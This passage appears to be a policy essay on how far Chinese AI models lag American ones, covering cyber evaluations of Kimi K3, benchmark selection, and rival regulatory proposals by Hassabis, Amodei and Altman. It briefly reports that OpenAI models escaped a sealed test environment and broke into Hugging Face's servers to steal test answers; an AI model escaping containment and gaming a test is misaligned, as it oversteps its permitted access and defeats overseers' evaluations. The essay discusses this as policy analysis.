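K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers K3's attempts to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target machine, but the leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

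On the simulated company network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). K3 had come close to the July frontier, but the American companies had newer models almost ready.

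### Why the numbers differ

The choice of benchmarks can change the estimated gap by half a year. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

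DeepSeek may simply have reported the tests on which V4 Pro did best. It may also have tuned the model to well-known benchmarks by training on similar problems, which can raise a score without improving the model as much at other work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected Moonshot of this, writing in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 had some "brittleness" that suggested tuning, though he has an obvious interest in a competitor's model being worse than it looks. Epoch AI says its own four-month figure may be too short partly for this reason, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's eight-month figure is less likely to be a product of selection, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

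Chinese models usually lag further behind on longer tasks. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 60% of ten-step tasks but only 19% of 32-step ones. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 90% and 72%. A small difference on short questions can therefore become a large one on long projects. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on UK AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven on the network attack. UK AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence, though, because it had fewer such tests and couldn't tell whether a model had stopped for lack of hacking skill or planning ability.

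Several of the measurements cover open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically. The two groups largely overlap, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But ByteDance, which Hassabis considered the most capable Chinese company, keeps its main models private, so measuring only open-weight models could overstate China's lag. The effect was small for Alibaba, whose private Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 in Epoch AI's scores, against 145.26 for its best open-weight model.

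American laboratories also have models that outsiders cannot test, so the measured lag understates the distance between the laboratories themselves. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it for almost four months. If the released model was about as good as the announced one, China's nine-month lag behind o3 in January 2026 was really 13 months. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and nobody outside them knows how good those are.

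None of these lags is adjusted for price. A 100-million-token attempt at UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found only one American model with a price and scores similar to V4 Pro's, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro scored slightly higher and was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared. For a customer with a fixed budget, V4 Pro may not have been behind.

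### A constant lag can hide a growing difference

A lag in months does not tell you how much better the leading model is, because that also depends on how fast models are improving. METR's time horizons make this easy to illustrate. If they double at a steady rate, and both sides improve equally fast, then

leader's time horizon ÷ follower's time horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

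| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |

Suppose the leading model can handle 20-hour tasks. A model six months behind could handle tasks of about 11 hours at the older rate, but only about 6 hours at the newer rate. Hassabis could therefore have given the same six-month figure in both years even if the difference between the models had grown a lot.

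This is an illustration, not a measurement of Chinese models. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and Chinese models may be improving faster or slower than American ones. A Lyptus Research study of hacking tasks, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, measured both the doubling time and the lag. Time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind the best private models, which could therefore handle hacking tasks about twice as long.

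The table also makes the recent narrowing look less impressive. At the 2026 rate, a three-month lag like the one Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro means that the leading model's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long, the same ratio as a six-month lag at the early 2025 rate. If those rates apply to Chinese models, China would have had to halve its lag just to keep that ratio from growing.

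## Does a small gap argue for racing or for cooperating?

People who agree that China is only months behind disagree about what the United States should do. Some think it must not stop, some think it should sell China fewer chips, and others think it needs an agreement with China. Each conclusion depends on both the length of the lag and what the leader or the follower would do next.

### Keep racing

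A country that is six months ahead loses its lead if it stops for six months while its rival carries on. President Donald Trump makes this argument. *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach* (Sen, 2026) reports that when reporters asked him about controls on AI in July 2026, he said his administration was looking at them but "also making sure that we lead". In August he was resisting new controls in Congress because they might burden a fast-growing industry, according to *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (PYMNTS, 2026).

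This is a good argument against a long pause by one side, but a much weaker one against a short delay or a pause that both sides keep. It also depends on the rival's models being the main danger. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that this happened on American chips, in an American data centre, for an American company. A longer lead over China would not have prevented it, and a laboratory in a hurry has less time to look for such behaviour.

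Racing may not lengthen the lead. If Chinese laboratories learn partly by distillation, releasing American models sooner also gives them better models to learn from sooner.

### Tighten export controls

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a longer lead so that American laboratories can slow down. He explained why on 20 January 2026, in a session with Hassabis at Davos that the World Economic Forum has transcribed. The laboratories can't slow down now, he said, because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace, and it would be very hard to enforce an agreement to slow down together. If America stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition left would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out. He compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would make some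 profit.

According to the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the American government's case for selling was that sales tie China to American supply chains. A more basic weakness in Amodei's plan is that a longer lead makes AI safer only if the companies use the extra time for safety, and nobody has tested his confidence that they would. When Amodei asked why they couldn't slow down to Hassabis's longer timetable for AGI, Minton Beddoes answered, "Well, you could just slow down." The leading American laboratories often release competing models within weeks of one another, so they would still have a reason to hurry if China were two years behind.

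It is also unclear how much the controls lengthen the lead. Moonshot released Kimi K3 despite them, and Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports speculation that the company had distilled American models or obtained Nvidia's best chips. K3's release doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them it might have come out earlier or been better.

### Seek agreement

A lead of a few months also offers little safety. If only American laboratories are careful with a dangerous capability, their care protects the world for only about as long as others take to match them. Among the heads of the large laboratories, Hassabis is the best-known supporter of international agreement, though he usually argues from the dangers of racing rather than from how short the lead is.

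Amodei's point about enforcement is the hardest objection for supporters of cooperation to answer. Inspectors can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one doing permitted work. Kahn adds that a government could build a model purely for military use, which rules about commercial release would not cover. A small gap makes cheating more tempting, because a country that secretly kept working through a six-month pause could end up level or ahead. China might also refuse a freeze that left it permanently in second place.

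A common testing standard would require less trust than a pause. Neither government gains from a freely available model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, so each has a reason to test its own companies' models even if it doubts the other's honesty.

### What Hassabis has argued

In February 2025, on the same visit to Paris in which he praised DeepSeek's engineering, Hassabis said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He thought rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, but said the world's record on climate "doesn't bode well". According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he had no specific plan for reaching such an agreement. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI safety.

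Hassabis's session with Amodei took place the same day he told Bloomberg that China was about six months behind. In it, he said an international understanding on issues such as minimum safety standards was "vitally needed", and that "a slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) describes both men as wanting restrictions on chip sales. In the transcript only Amodei argues for them, so the session doesn't show whether Hassabis agrees.

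Ahmed (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* that Hassabis conceded in April that international cooperation was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today". In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that if he could have waved a magic wand, researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the internationally funded particle physics laboratory near Geneva. AGI might then have come ten years later, and the world could have used specialised systems such as AlphaFold in the meantime. He did not propose moving the work to such an institution now.

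At Stanford he also described a "double race", between companies and between countries, and called it a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A laboratory that skips a month of testing gains a month on a careful rival and avoids losing a month to a careless one, so all of them skip it. The temptation is greatest where the gaps are smallest, because saving a month can change the order of American companies that are weeks apart but won't put a country six months behind into the lead.

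### The Frontier AI Standards Body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States go first by setting up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms pay for and that polices them under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the money. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, he told Axios, and he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

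The body would choose a set of benchmarks and call any model that scored high enough "frontier-class". Companies would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security, and would eventually write their own secret tests so that companies could not tune models to them.

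Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of deploying a frontier model in the American market. The rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, but weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

Part of this already existed. In June, an executive order had created a voluntary 30-day window that gave national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities but no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Hassabis mainly added the independent body, a way to make testing compulsory, and the possibility of a slowdown.

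### The 18-month warning

Hassabis's 18-month warning about open models runs to about January 2028. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading ones by four to seven months at hacking, so the part of his warning about today's hacking capabilities should come true well before then. He thought the biological and nuclear threats "may soon emerge". If open models pose those threats 18 months after his warning, and are six months behind, the leading closed models will pose them within about a year of it.

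The plan is weakest against this danger. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so testing has to happen before the parameters are public, and for a Chinese model that depends on its developer agreeing. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to testing, since the only incentive he offers is access to American customers. That access has some value. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. But many of these users pay the developer nothing, which limits what it would lose if it were shut out.

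The benchmark threshold creates another difficulty. Hassabis wants the body to update it regularly as AI improves. If the threshold rises with the best models, an open model six months behind could fall below it and escape testing, even if it had abilities that the testers considered dangerous half a year earlier. A threshold fixed at a level of danger would avoid this, but he does not say which kind he means.

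### What would a delay cost?

If American companies wait the full 30 days and Chinese companies don't, the review uses up a third of a three-month lead or a sixth of a six-month one. This loss does not accumulate, because every later American model also comes out 30 days late.

The real loss would probably be smaller. Companies already test their models before release and could do some of that testing during the review, while their researchers kept using and improving the model. Chinese developers who wanted to distil it would also have to wait for the release. Releases can be delayed even without an orderly review. Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks in June negotiating the release of models that the government had frozen without an established procedure.

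A slowdown in development would reduce the American lead far more. The table's figures apply if only American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones continue at their usual speed.

| What American laboratories do | Starting three months ahead | Starting six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Release each model 30 days late | 2 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| Work at half speed for six months | level | 3 months ahead |
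| Stop for six months | 3 months behind | level |

The last row may be too pessimistic. If Hassabis's low opinion of Chinese innovation is right, Chinese laboratories would catch up with a slower America and then have little left to copy. That is a reason to think America could slow down without falling behind, though he does not seem to have made this argument. I would not want a government to rely on it, because DeepSeek has already produced many useful methods.

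### Objections to the plan

Executives mostly welcomed the proposal. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. The harshest criticism came from people who think AI could kill everyone.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was disappointed that the body would find out whether models are dangerous with "no plan for what to do once they are". His criticism is fair for the voluntary stage, when a company could release a model that failed the tests, but less so for the compulsory stage, when such a model could not go on sale in America. Soares also complained that Hassabis wrote only that "experts disagree", when they disagree over whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5% or at least 50%.

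Aaron Scher, a researcher on AI governance, doubted that the body could enforce a slowdown or check that companies were obeying one. He wants a long-term international treaty. He also objected that the plan seems to cover only models that companies intend to release, while much of the risk comes from models they use internally. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection, because it happened inside OpenAI's research environment, before any review window would have opened. As a remedy, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies commit for several years to giving evaluators money and access, including access to unreleased systems.

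Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur and campaigner, rejected the whole approach. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and not to give the industry regulatory power. Whether he is right depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is. A month of testing is a tiny response to a 50% chance of catastrophe, and looks modest even if the chance is 5%.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, thought the plan better than nothing but considered FINRA a poor model, because companies can come to control a regulator they pay for. FINRA's record gives some grounds for this worry. Kahn cites the consulting firm SLCG, which found that FINRA labelled no brokerage "restricted" in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral.

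### The rival designs

Amodei and Altman had published their own plans in the weeks before. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the three plans by the existing regulator each man used as a model.

| Proposed by | Modelled on | Who would be in charge | What happens to those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | The agency can block the release from the first day |
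| Hassabis | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nothing formal at first, later exclusion from the American market |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | An American-led international forum | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |

Amodei's agency would be the strictest within the United States. It could also reverse a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), though this would have little effect on an open-weight model. Altman's forum has the widest reach in principle, but a short lag weakens its main threat, because a country that loses access to American models can use Chinese ones that are a few months older and often free.

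The Trump administration took up a version of Hassabis's idea but had not settled on it by the autumn. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body before the effort stalled. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Hassabis hoped the body would open this year, but with less than a month left, no report of it starting work has turned up.

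### China's offer

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. He promised to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kahn reports that Xi also offered Chinese AI technology and training to developing nations.

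Hassabis wants the most powerful models tested before release, while Xi's promises were mainly about who gets to use AI. Xi did call for AI to remain under human control, but neither Kahn nor Chatham House mentions any plan for the new organisation to test models or hold them back. Chatham House regards the organisation as a competitive move, much like Washington's own policies, and sees it as a way to counterbalance American influence.

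Xi's offer is attractive to poorer countries because it brings usable models now, while the American plan brings mostly rules. A short lag makes the offer more attractive, since it means the Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Even American allies may hesitate over Hassabis's plan. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let a body funded by American companies set international standards.

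Hassabis hopes that other countries will eventually build shared standards on the American ones, but the early talks did not include China on equal terms. At the G7 summit in June, which he attended, executives and leaders discussed a forum for "the different democratic countries", as an OpenAI official put it in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). The United Nations offers a wider venue, and all 193 members had seats at its first dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

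The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, shows how little the main competitors have agreed on. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, The Next Web reported, but China, the United States, Google and Meta did not. Hassabis had by then handed over day-to-day management of DeepMind, and no explanation from Google has come to light, so Google's absence is weak evidence about his views.
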